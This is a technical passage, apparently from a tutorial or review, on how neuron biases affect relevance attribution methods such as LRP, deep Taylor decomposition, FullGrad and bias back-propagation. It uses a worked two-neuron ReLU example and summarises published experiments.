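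$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left[(x_{i'} - l_{i'})\, w_{i'j}^+ + (x_{i'} - h_{i'})\, w_{i'j}^-\right]} R_j.$$

Suppose both inputs of neuron A can range from −1 to 3. The search lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ until both equal 1.4. The messages to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. Input $x_2$ gets positive relevance because it could have been higher, which would have reduced A further.

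The paper's supplement also derives the z-rule, which shrinks all inputs toward zero together, so $v_i = x_i$. Without biases, the z-rule is the same as LRP-0.

### Where the sign of the bias enters

Montavon and colleagues require $b_j \leq 0$ so that the function computed by the whole network has a root at the origin. When all inputs are zero, each neuron outputs $\max(0, b_j)$, so the network's output is zero if no bias is positive. They write that the condition also makes standard Taylor decomposition applicable.

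The derivation of the rules uses the condition in a different way. At the far end of the z⁺-rule's segment, only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so the pre-activation is $\sum_i x_i w_{ij}^- + b_j$. The sum over $i$ cannot be positive. If the bias isn't positive either, the neuron is off at the far end, so its pre-activation must reach zero somewhere along the segment. The same holds for the zᴮ-rule's segment, because every term at its far end is zero or negative.

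But $b_j \leq 0$ is a stronger condition than the z⁺-rule requires. The segment it searches contains a root whenever the negative contributions at least cancel the bias. For a neuron that is active at $x$, the table lists the exact condition under which each search finds a root. The last column applies these conditions to neuron A at $(2, 1)$, with pixel limits of −1 and 3 for the zᴮ-rule.

| Where the root should lie | Exact condition | Largest bias that A can have |
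|---|---|---|
| At the origin, for the whole network | every $b_j \leq 0$ | 0 |
| On the z-rule's segment | $b_j \leq 0$ | 0 |
| On the z⁺-rule's segment | $b_j \leq -\sum_i x_i w_{ij}^-$ | 1 |
| On the zᴮ-rule's segment | $b_j \leq -\sum_i (l_i w_{ij}^+ + h_i w_{ij}^-)$ | 4 |
| Anywhere on the w²-rule's line | at least one weight is not zero | no limit |

The condition for the z⁺-rule depends on the input, so a neuron with a positive bias can satisfy it for one image and violate it for another. A neuron with only positive weights, such as B, has no negative contributions, so any positive bias violates the condition. The zᴮ-rule's condition depends only on the weights and the pixel limits. It allows larger positive biases because the search can set every pixel to the value that lowers the pre-activation most. The w²-rule needs no condition on the sign of the bias, because its search lowers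 the pre-activation at a constant rate until it reaches zero, whatever the starting value.

### Two positive biases in the running example

If neuron A has a bias of +0.5 and B's stays at zero, A outputs 1.5 at $(2, 1)$. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.5 reduces A's output to zero, so $(0.5, 1)$ is a root on the segment, and the z⁺-rule correctly assigns $x_1$ the full 1.5.

However, the network as a whole no longer has a root among the non-negative inputs, because B is zero only at the origin, where A outputs 0.5. Each neuron still has a root on its own segment, $(0.5, 1)$ for A and the origin for B, so expanding neuron by neuron works here.

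With a bias of +1.5, neuron A outputs 2.5. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output to 0.5, so the segment ends without reaching a root. The z⁺-rule's formula still gives an answer if one ignores the bias. Its denominator is 2, so $t = 2.5 / 2 = 1.25$, which is beyond the end of the segment at $t = 1$. The corresponding root is $(-0.5, 1)$, but a ReLU neuron cannot output the −0.5 needed for $x_1$. The rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 2.5, although setting $x_1$ to zero lowers A's output by only 2. The other 0.5 comes from the part of the bias that $x_2$ does not cancel.

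Permitted roots still exist elsewhere. The w²-rule finds one at $(0.75, 2.25)$, but reaching it means raising $x_2$, which then gets half of the relevance. If neuron B has a positive bias, no non-negative input can switch it off.

The wrong score for $x_1$ is hard to notice, because the messages from A still add up to 2.5 and none of them is negative. Conservation fails only in a more extreme case. At the input $(0, 1)$, with the same bias of +1.5, A outputs 0.5 even though no input contributes positively. The denominator in the z⁺-rule is then zero, and no input can receive the relevance.

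The proofs that the rules are conservative and positive use the assumption that the bias is not positive to handle neurons with no positive contributions. Without a positive bias, such a neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. The w²-rule needs the same argument for a neuron whose weights are all zero, because a positive bias would give that neuron a constant positive output and no root.

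Montavon and colleagues knew that large image classifiers break their condition that biases not be positive, and when they explained two such classifiers, they assigned some of the relevance to the positive biases. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes the two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition as which root to use and how to redistribute the bias.

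### A root without a slope

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) dispute the argument about the origin with a counter-example in which every bias is −1. At the origin, every pre-activation is −1 and every neuron outputs zero, so the function is zero there. But a small change to the inputs doesn't activate any neuron, so the gradient is also zero, and an expansion at the origin gives every input a relevance of zero.

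With both biases at −1, the two-neuron network outputs 2 at $(2, 1)$. All of it comes from B, because A is exactly at its threshold. The expansion at the origin attributes none of this output to the inputs, so the residual is the whole output, as it was with $x^2$.

Sixt and Landgraf point out that a first-order expansion is exact only if the root is in the same linear region as the input. An input with a positive output lies in a region where the gradient is not zero, which cannot be the region around the origin. This is true whenever all biases are negative, not only when they equal −1, because the neurons are then all off in some neighborhood of the origin. The origin lies at the edge of a neuron's active region only if that neuron's bias is exactly zero. The condition $b_j \leq 0$ therefore guarantees that the origin is a root, but not that the output can be explained from it.

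This objection does not apply to the rules for the one-layer network, because they use a separate root for each neuron, at the edge of that neuron's active region. For B with a bias of −1, the edge is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The z⁺-rule's segment from $(2, 1)$ meets this line at $(2/3, 1/3)$. The slope is nonzero on the side of the line containing $(2, 1)$ and zero on the other, so one has to use the slope from the side containing $(2, 1)$. B's messages are then 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to its full output of 2.

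Samek and colleagues had avoided the ambiguity at the kink by placing the reference point just inside the active region, where the pre-activation is a tiny positive number. The amount of relevance left over can be made as small as one likes. Sixt and Landgraf describe the same choice of slope when they derive the one-layer rules, and accept any point on the active side of a neuron as valid for its expansion. The counter-example thus removes one reason for the bias condition and leaves the other, the guaranteed root on the segment, in place. (Their wider critique concerns what happens when one stacks these expansions in a deep network.)

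### From one layer to many

In the one-layer network, the relevance of a hidden neuron is its output, which is a known function of the inputs. In a deeper network, the neuron's relevance also depends on everything in the layers above. Montavon and colleagues replace this relevance with a relevance model, a simplified function of the activations in the layer below, so that they can still apply a Taylor expansion.

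Samek and colleagues give the shortest version. Suppose that a neuron's relevance is its output times a positive constant, $R_j = x_j c_j$. The constant can move inside the ReLU:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} c_j + b_j c_j\Big).$$

This is again a ReLU neuron, with its weights and bias multiplied by $c_j$. They call it a relevance neuron. Since $c_j$ is positive, the new bias has the same sign as the old one, so the segment contains a root under the same condition as before. The factor $c_j$ also cancels from the shares, so the z⁺-rule applies unchanged.

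To continue downward, the relevances one layer below must have the same form. Under the z⁺-rule they are $R_i = x_i c_i$ with

$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j.$$

This factor is never negative, but it depends on $x_i$ through the denominator and through $R_j$, so it isn't exactly constant. Samek and colleagues regard the dependence as very weak because two nested sums dilute it.

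The two-neuron network is too small for that. With zero biases and $x_1 > x_2 > 0$, the factor for the first input is

$$c_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_1} + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{x_1 + x_2} = 2 - \frac{x_2}{x_1}.$$

The factor is 1.5 at $(2, 1)$, which again gives a relevance of 3. If $x_1$ rises to 4, the factor becomes 1.75, and if $x_1$ falls to 1, it becomes 1. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, changing one activation should affect the factor much less. But the search for a root may change many activations by a lot at once, so the factor may still change considerably. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the factor could at best be locally constant, if the root stays in the same linear region.

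Montavon and colleagues' own version, the training-free relevance model, also covers pooling, which combines several neurons into one value $x_k$, for example their sum or their maximum. If the layer above the pool used the z⁺-rule, the relevance of the pooled value is

$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big) \cdot c_k \cdot d_k.$$

The model treats the last two factors as constants:

- $c_k$ is the pooled value divided by the plain sum of the neurons in the pool. It equals 1 for sum-pooling. For max-pooling over the values 4 and 1, it is 4/5.
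- $d_k$ contains the influence of the layers above. It equals $\sum_l w_{kl}^+ R_l / \sum_{k'} x_{k'} w_{k'l}^+$, with the denominator taken separately for each higher neuron $l$.

They give an argument for each factor. The ratio $c_k$ doesn't change if all activations in the pool are multiplied by the same number or swap places, and in a large pool, independent variations look much like swaps. The factor $d_k$ depends on $x_k$ most directly through the denominator, where $x_k$ is one of many terms. This argument leaves out the indirect dependence through the higher relevances $R_l$, which also depend on $x_k$.

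Fixing both factors leaves the one-layer network times a constant. The pool divides its relevance among its neurons in proportion to their activations, and each neuron passes its relevance on by one of the three rules. Since the formula for $d_k$ assumes the z⁺-rule in the layer above, every layer must use that rule except the lowest, which can use the w²- or zᴮ-rule. A root is then guaranteed to lie on the segment only if the biases are non-positive in every ReLU layer that uses the z⁺- or zᴮ-rule.

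Montavon and colleagues also propose a relevance model that has to be trained, the min-max model. It predicts the relevance of a pooled value from the activations below, using a small network with weights of its own. The bias of each of its neurons is

$$a_j = \min\Big(0, \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big),$$

where $v_{lj}$ and $d_j$ are trained parameters. The minimum keeps the bias from ever being positive. The condition thus holds by construction in the model, whatever the biases in that layer of the original network. In return, someone has to train the model, and the relevances add up only as accurately as it predicts.

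Researchers still use the same technique for other kinds of classifier. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) explains a support vector machine, which classifies an input by comparing it with selected training examples. The method approximates the relevance of a pair of these examples by a linear function times a factor held constant. The approximation is especially accurate when one pair dominates. The user directly sets where the reference points lie on their segments with a parameter between 0 and 1.

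### The experiment on pairs of digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network that met their condition. Each input was a 28×56-pixel image of two handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, placed side by side. The network had to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. In the positive examples, the other digit was a distractor between 4 and 9. The target output was 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 if there wasn't, so that all positive examples would have about the same amount of relevance to distribute.

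The network in the preprint summed the outputs of 400 hidden ReLU neurons. All biases started at zero, and training kept them at or below zero for 300,000 steps. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and the zᴮ-rule used the same limits.

The experiment compared the w²- and zᴮ-rules with sensitivity analysis and with a Taylor expansion of the whole network. For the whole-network expansion, the researchers accepted the nearest point at which the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. All four methods put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. Sensitivity analysis also marked the empty border of the image, and the whole-network expansion picked out relevant pixels but missed parts of the digit. Both rules produced blurred heatmaps, but those from the zᴮ-rule were complete and well aligned with the digit, while those from the w²-rule were not quite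 aligned.

Conservation was tested by plotting the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for many images, and positivity by counting how often each relevance value occurred. The w²- and zᴮ-rules passed both tests. The whole-network expansion gave mostly positive values but lost a large fraction of the relevance.

These checks confirm the algebra and the code, but they provide little evidence about whether the explanations are right. Under both rules, the shares at each neuron are non-negative and add up to one, so the results were certain to pass. The uniform heatmap would also pass. The checks do not test the bias condition either, because the same two rules would almost always pass them with positive biases. A comparison with an otherwise identical network whose biases could become positive would have been more informative, but the experiment did not include one.

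A second network had two such layers, each with 400 ReLU neurons. Here the whole-network expansion and sensitivity analysis produced noisier heatmaps, which supports expanding one neuron at a time. The journal version reports only this network. The training-free model conserved relevance exactly and the min-max model nearly did, and their heatmaps were of similar quality. Montavon and colleagues take this as a sign that treating $c_k$ and $d_k$ as constants does little harm in practice. This is some evidence, but it comes from a small network with sum-pooling, where $c_k$ is constant, so it only tests the assumption about $d_k$.

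The supplement to the preprint compares the new rules with older LRP rules on the same task. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 produced a large amount of negative relevance on the digits, although it worked well on one of the large image classifiers. The best LRP settings generally varied between networks, whereas deep Taylor decomposition gave similar-looking heatmaps across them. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged these advantages and left explaining them to future work.

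## Where does relevance go when a bias is not zero?

Under LRP-0, a bias takes a share of its neuron's relevance, just as an input does. The pre-activation $z_j$ in the rule's denominator now includes the bias, so the inputs' contributions add up to $z_j - b_j$ instead of $z_j$. Their messages therefore add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_j - b_j}{z_j} R_j = \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right) R_j.$$

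The bias receives a share $\frac{b_j}{z_j} R_j$ of the neuron's relevance, and the inputs receive the rest. Bach and colleagues derived this formula and wrote that the bias absorbs or injects relevance. If an active neuron has positive relevance, a positive bias leaves the inputs with less than $R_j$ in total, while a negative bias has a negative share and leaves them with more. If the neuron's relevance is negative, both effects reverse.

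If neuron A in the two-neuron example has a bias of +0.5 and B's bias stays at zero, then at the input $(2, 1)$ A outputs 1.5 and the network outputs 4.5. A's messages are 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the bias. B's messages are 2 and 1, so the inputs receive $(4, 0)$ in total. If A's bias is −0.5 instead, A outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 3.5, but the messages are the same and the inputs still receive $(4, 0)$. Their sum is 0.5 more than the output, and the bias's share of −0.5 makes up the difference.

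The inputs get the same relevance for both biases because LRP-0 still equals gradient×input in a ReLU network. The proof used only the fact that an active neuron's output equals its pre-activation, which is true with or without a bias. A bias changes the gradient only if it switches a neuron on or off, and here A is active in both cases.

The fraction $b_j / z_j$ has no upper or lower limit. At the input $(0, 1)$ with a bias of +1.5, neuron A has a pre-activation of 0.5. The bias gets 1.5, which is three times A's relevance, and $x_2$ gets −1. A negative bias has the largest effect, relative to the neuron's relevance, when the neuron is barely active. If the contributions add up to 2 and the bias is −1.9, the inputs get 20 times the neuron's relevance and the bias gets −19 times.

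Adding up the shares over all layers gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i + \sum_j \frac{b_j}{z_j} R_j,$$

where the second sum includes every neuron that has a bias. It can be larger than the output itself. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, multiplied the activations in each layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 by their gradients, which amounts to computing their LRP-0 relevances. For a picture of a gazelle with a class score of 18.3, the layer totals were far from 18.3, and many were negative. In those layers, the biases further up accounted for more than the whole score. (Most of these biases came from normalization layers.)

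### Four ways to treat the bias

The bias can be treated as an extra input neuron whose value is always 1 and whose weight is $b_j$. LRP-0 then conserves relevance, but the bias's share stops at the extra neuron because nothing lies below it. The ε-rule works the same way, except that ε also absorbs a share. With ε = 1 and a bias of +0.5, neuron A passes 1.2 to $x_1$ and −0.6 to $x_2$, while the bias absorbs 0.3 and ε absorbs 0.6. A user can't tell from the inputs' total alone how much relevance went to the bias and how much to ε.

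The αβ-rule puts a positive bias with the positive contributions and a negative one with the negative contributions. In the notation of Montavon and colleagues,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+ + b_j^+} - \beta \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^- + b_j^-} \right) R_j.$$

With a bias of −0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, neuron A's relevance of 0.5 splits into 1 for $x_1$, −1/3 for $x_2$ and −1/6 for the bias.

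**Only positive biases in the denominator.** Setting α = 1 and β = 0 in the same formula gives the z⁺-rule with $\max(0, b_j)$ added to its denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ + \max(0, b_j)} R_j.$$

Montavon and colleagues used this rule for CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large image classifiers whose biases did not meet their sign condition, and changed the denominator of the zᴮ-rule in the same way for the lowest layer. With a bias of +0.5, A's denominator is 2.5 and its relevance is 1.5, so $x_1$ gets 1.2 and the bias gets 0.3. Adding B's messages gives the inputs $(3.2, 1)$. The bias gets 0.3 here but 0.5 under LRP-0 because the z⁺-rule gives $x_2$ no message from A. To account for $x_2$'s contribution of −1, the rule reduces the shares of $x_1$ and the bias by a total of 1, in proportion to their size. A negative bias gets no share, and its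 effect comes entirely out of the relevance of the positive inputs.

This treatment also repairs the search for a root, which can now lower the bias along with the positive inputs and so always reaches a point where the neuron is off. With a bias of +0.5, the search stops when $x_1$ has fallen to 0.8 and the bias to 0.2. But training has fixed the bias at 0.5, so this is a root of a slightly different network, and no input to the original network can produce it.

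The heatmaps for the two classifiers covered whole objects, including both frogs in one picture. Montavon and colleagues didn't vary how they treated the biases in this experiment, so it can't show whether the extra term in the denominator helped.

**Leaving the bias out.** If the denominator contains only the inputs' contributions, the messages add up to $R_j$ again. Montavon and colleagues derived the z- and z⁺-rules in this form for zero or negative biases. Leaving the bias out is equivalent to dividing its share among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.

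For the z⁺-rule, leaving the bias out of the denominator works well as long as the bias is negative, and gives the same result as the previous treatment. For LRP-0 it can fail badly, because the denominator can be close to zero even though the neuron is clearly active. At $(1.1, 1)$ with a bias of +0.5, neuron A's contributions add up to 0.1 and its relevance is 0.6, so the messages are 6.6 and −6. The denominator can also be negative. At $(0, 1)$ with a bias of +1.5, the only contribution to A is −1 from $x_2$. Dividing −1 by −1 gives $x_2$ the full relevance of +0.5, although $x_2$ lowered A's output.

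**Spreading the bias equally.** Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute the bias's relevance onto the inputs if necessary. The simplest way is to give each of a neuron's $n$ inputs the same amount. Some versions of LRP for LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one element at a time, build this into the ε-rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\left(b_j + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_j)\right)}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_j)} R_j.$$

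The shares add up to one for any bias and any ε. With a bias of +0.5 and a negligible ε, each input of neuron A gets 0.25 more than under LRP-0.

In a deeper network, equal spreading has the odd side effect of giving some relevance to hidden neurons that are off. When such a neuron passes this relevance on, the denominator contains its negative pre-activation. Suppose the neuron has contributions of 1 and −3, no bias, and a relevance of 0.1. Again with a negligible ε, it passes −0.05 to the input that pushed it toward activation and +0.15 to the input that kept it off.

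The table applies the treatments to the whole example at $(2, 1)$. The network's output is 3.5 with a bias of −0.5 and 4.5 with a bias of +0.5.

| Treatment | Inputs, $b_A = -0.5$ | Bias | Inputs, $b_A = +0.5$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias as extra neuron | (4, 0) | −0.5 | (4, 0) | 0.5 |
| z⁺-rule, $\max(0, b_j)$ in denominator | (2.5, 1) | 0 | (3.2, 1) | 0.3 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | (3, 0.5) | none | (5, −0.5) | none |
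| z⁺-rule, bias left out | (2.5, 1) | none | (3.5, 1) | none |
| LRP-0, bias spread equally | (3.75, −0.25) | none | (4.25, 0.25) | none |

Even the sign of $x_2$'s relevance varies. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 2.5 with the negative bias and by 3.5 with the positive one, while setting $x_2$ to zero doesn't change the output in either case. The relevance matches the effect of $x_1$ under the z⁺-rule without the bias and that of $x_2$ under LRP-0 with an extra neuron, but no row matches both.

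DeepLIFT, a method closely related to LRP, avoids the question by comparing the input with a reference input. Each neuron passes on only the difference between its outputs for the two inputs, and subtracting one pre-activation from the other cancels the bias. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference and a bias of +0.5, its basic rule gives $(4, 0)$, which sums to the output of 4.5 minus the reference output of 0.5. With a bias of −0.5 it gives $(3, 0.5)$, the same as LRP-0 with the bias left out. The drawback is that the scores depend on the choice of reference.

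### Two packages, two answers

The choice of how to treat a bias is often hidden in software. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, presented an R package for attribution methods and compared its results with those of existing Python packages. They generated 1,600 small untrained networks, with and without biases, and ran each on 16 random inputs. For LRP, innsight agreed with Captum 0.6.0 and Zennit 0.5.0 to within rounding error on the rules they had in common. It mostly agreed with innvestigate 2.0.2 on LRP-0 and the ε-rule, but the two packages differed substantially on the αβ-rule, and only in networks with biases.

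Koenen and Wright reduced the disagreement to a single neuron with one input, $w = 1$, $b = -0.25$ and $x = 1$. Its output is 0.75. With α = 1, innsight gave the input a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate gave it 1. With α = 2, the results were 1.5 and 2. They write that innvestigate likely added the negative bias to the positive contributions. That would explain its relevance of 1 for α = 1, since $1 / (1 - 0.25) \cdot 0.75 = 1$.

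innsight's result matches the published formula, which groups a negative bias with the negative contributions. The value of 1 is still reasonable, since LRP-0 and gradient×input also give it for this neuron. But people often choose α = 1 because it is supposed to conserve relevance when biases are negative, and innvestigate 2.0.2 failed to do so without any warning. In the two-neuron example with a bias of −0.5, the same calculation would give the inputs relevances of $(2.67, 1)$, which add up to more than the output of 3.5. These findings hold for the versions that Koenen and Wright tested. Running the single-neuron example is a quick way to check any other version.

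### Reporting the biases separately

Instead of hiding the bias's share or moving it to the inputs, one can report it. In a ReLU network under LRP-0, $R_j / z_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to an active neuron, and adding a small amount to the neuron's bias has the same effect as adding it to the neuron's output. The bias's share is therefore $b_j \cdot \partial f / \partial b_j$, and the sum over the whole network becomes

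$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

This is the full-gradient decomposition of Srinivas and Fleuret. They prove it without using LRP, by treating each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so its gradient×input terms sum to its output. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) arranges the same terms in a matrix with one row per class and the combined bias term in the last column. In the paper's numerical check, the bias identity held to within about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

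Srinivas and Fleuret also explain why a heatmap over the inputs can't do the same job. A map is complete if one can recover the output from the map and the input. It has weak dependence if it stays the same throughout a linear region and depends only on the weights and the constant that apply there. They prove that no map has both properties for every piecewise linear function. The proof uses their parameter count for linear models. A map has one number fewer than the model has parameters, so two different functions must share a map. Strictly, this requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters, since otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. In ReLU networks without biases, the plain gradient has both properties.

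The full list of terms has both properties, but it can still be unsatisfying as an explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

at $x = 2$. The output is 1 and the slope is zero, so the decomposition assigns the whole output to the outer constant and nothing to $x$. They prefer this to choosing a baseline. Yet the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0, and most people would say that $x$ had something to do with it. The decomposition correctly describes the formula that applies at $x = 2$, but leaves out how the input got into that region.

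A large network has too many bias terms to read as a list, so for convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a heatmap called FullGrad. A convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a small image for each channel. FullGrad takes the absolute values of each image, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges the image to the size of the input. It then adds all the images to a gradient×input map processed the same way.

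FullGrad's final saliency map is no longer a decomposition of the network's output. The rescaling gives a channel with tiny bias terms as much weight as one with large terms, and the absolute values remove the signs. As the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also points out, FullGrad leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which don't correspond to any position in the image.

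FullGrad did well in two tests. In one, Srinivas and Fleuret blackened the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured how much the output of a VGG-16 network changed. FullGrad caused the smallest change among the methods they compared, which included plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, so it was best at finding unimportant pixels. In the other test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR-100 images and trained a new network on what was left. Accuracy fell most when FullGrad had chosen the pixels. A version of FullGrad that kept the signs worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a task that depends on signs.

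These tests don't show that the bias terms caused FullGrad's success, because FullGrad also differs from plain gradients in combining maps from many layers. To separate the two effects, Grabska-Barwińska replaced each bias term with the activation of the same layer times its gradient, which is the LRP-0 relevance. The test removed pixels, least important first, until the network changed its decision, and measured how much of the image had been removed. In VGG-16, the activation maps beat the bias maps in every layer, and combining the activation maps of just the top three layers beat FullGrad. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that FullGrad owes its success to combining layers, not to the exact decomposition. The comparison used a slightly different FullGrad, which combined the bias terms of each layer before taking absolute values, so it doesn't show how the original would have performed. It is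 still a more direct test of whether bias terms help than the earlier ones.

### Sending the biases back to the inputs

Wang and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same decomposition. Within a linear region, the network computes $w \cdot x + c$, and they wanted to know which inputs the constant $c$ belongs to. Their algorithm, bias back-propagation, starts with the bias of the output neuron and works downward:

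1. Split the bias attribution of each neuron among its inputs, with shares that add up to one.
2. Add up what each lower neuron receives, and add that neuron's own bias, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it.
3. Repeat this one layer further down, until everything has reached the input.

The attributions then add up to exactly $c$. Together with the gradient×input scores, they add up to the output.

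As with LRP, everything depends on how step 1 chooses the shares. Wang and colleagues propose three options. The first treats the bias as a correction. If a neuron's bias is negative, they reason, its positive contributions must have been larger than desirable, so the inputs with the largest positive contributions should get most of the bias. If the bias is positive, the most negative contributions should get most of it. The share of input $i$ is

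$$\frac{\exp\left(-\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\, x_i w_{ij} / T\right)}{\sum_{i'} \exp\left(-\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\, x_{i'} w_{i'j} / T\right)},$$

where the sum includes only inputs whose contribution isn't zero. The parameter $T$ controls how unequal the shares are. The other two options base the shares on how much each input contributes to the neuron.

For neuron A with a bias of −0.5 and $T = 1$, $x_1$ gets about 95% of the bias. Adding each input's share to its gradient×input score gives $(3.52, -0.02)$. With a bias of +0.5, the shares are reversed and the result is $(4.02, 0.48)$. Nearly all of the positive bias then goes to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ lowered A's output.

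The exponential function also makes the shares depend on the scale of the contributions. Wang and colleagues set $T$ to 1 for their image examples. With that setting, if all contributions lie between −0.1 and 0.1, as they easily might in a layer with many inputs, no share can be more than about 1.22 times another. The method then spreads the bias almost equally over all inputs with nonzero contributions.

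The bias back-propagation paper reports that the bias maps show meaningful features that the gradient misses, such as the fire behind a fireguard. On ImageNet, between 55% and 59% of the pixels in the top tenth of the bias maps were not in the gradient maps, depending on the option used. This shows that the maps are different, but a random map would also differ from the gradient. The digit-changing test is better evidence. In that test, bias back-propagation responded to the choice of class about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did.

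### Does spreading a constant explain anything?

For the bias of the output neuron, the answer is surely no. Like the 3 in $2x + 3$, it belongs to no input.

A hidden neuron's bias affects the output only while the neuron is active, which depends on the inputs. The constant $c$ therefore varies from one linear region to the next and can carry information about the input. To measure how much, Wang and colleagues trained networks with biases and then classified the test images using only the $w \cdot x$ part or only the constant part of each class score.

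| Dataset | Full network | Only $w \cdot x$ | Only the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on the two datasets with ten classes and 1% on CIFAR-100. The constants alone do much better, so an explanation that ignores the biases leaves out much of what these networks use.

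But the constant depends on which neurons are active, and that depends on many inputs at once, so it doesn't follow that each input has its own share. For example, neuron A has a bias of +0.5. At $x_2 = 1$, it is active only if $x_1$ is above 0.5, and at $x_1 = 2$, it is active only if $x_2$ is below 2.5. So $x_1$ helps to keep the neuron active, and therefore to keep the bias's contribution of 0.5, while $x_2$ works against it. Equal spreading credits each input with 0.25. Bias back-propagation gives almost all of the 0.5 to $x_2$. Leaving the bias out of LRP-0's denominator gives 1 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. These signs are right, but the same treatment produced the absurd results near a zero denominator. All three methods restore the sum, so conservation can't help to choose between them.

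Perhaps the best argument for passing a bias's relevance back to the input is that it shows where in the image the neuron was activated. In a convolutional network, each neuron responds to a small patch of the image. If a neuron's bias contributed to the score, something in that patch activated the neuron, so it is reasonable to assign the bias's relevance to the patch. How to divide that relevance among the patch's pixels is still arbitrary.

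How much biases affect relevance depends on the network. Grabska-Barwińska compared the LRP-0 relevances of hidden layers before and after removing all biases. In VGG-16, the correlation was above 0.95 in every layer. In ResNet-50, it was high only in the top two layers and fell to about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer.

Grabska-Barwińska also used the further-trained ResNet-50 without biases to test whether conservation itself improves explanations. Its relevances added up to the class score in every layer without redistribution. The signed maps became more accurate, but the best maps of absolute values, which show only where the important regions are, did not improve. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that an exact sum is not essential for interpretability. The test measured whether a map ranks pixels correctly by importance. A user who wants to read the relevances as shares of the score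 still needs them to add up.

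## Can a network be trained without biases, or only with negative ones, and at what cost?

One can avoid the problem of biases during training instead of dealing with it in the finished network. One way is to keep every bias at or below zero, for example by resetting positive biases to zero after each training step. Montavon and colleagues imposed this constraint on their network for pairs of digits. The other way is to build the network without biases.

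Non-positive biases guarantee that deep Taylor decomposition finds a root for the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules. They also make it safer to leave the bias out of LRP-0's denominator. The contributions to a neuron add up to $z_j - b_j$, which is at least $z_j$ when $b_j \le 0$, so the denominator of an active neuron can't be closer to zero than its pre-activation. But non-positive biases don't make gradient×input conservative. With a bias of −0.5 on neuron A, the relevances of the two-neuron network's inputs added up to 4, while the output was 3.5. In a deeper network the sum can also fall short of the output, because some neurons lower the output.

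Removing the biases also fixes gradient×input. It deals with Sixt and Landgraf's counter-example too, because the slope is then constant from the input to the origin.

The table assumes a ReLU network and a positive output score.

| Rule | Every bias at or below zero | No biases |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺- and zᴮ-rule, bias left out | conservation and positivity | conservation and positivity |
| LRP-0 and γ-rule, bias left out | conservation | conservation |
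| gradient×input, or LRP-0 with the bias as an extra neuron | no conservation over the inputs | conservation |
| ε-rule | biases and ε take a share | only ε takes a share |

### Homogeneity and Euler's theorem

A function is positively homogeneous if multiplying its input by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$:

$$f(cx) = c\,f(x).$$

Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive factor $c$ also multiplies its output by $c$. In the first layer, the pre-activation of neuron $j$ becomes $\sum_i c\,x_i w_{ij} = c\,z_j$. Its output becomes $\max(0, c\,z_j) = c \max(0, z_j)$, because a positive factor cannot change the sign of $z_j$. These outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

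Max-pooling and average-pooling also pass the factor on. Batch normalization, which many image classifiers use between layers, does not, because in a trained network it subtracts a fixed mean and adds a learned constant. This introduces a bias even if the layer before it has none.

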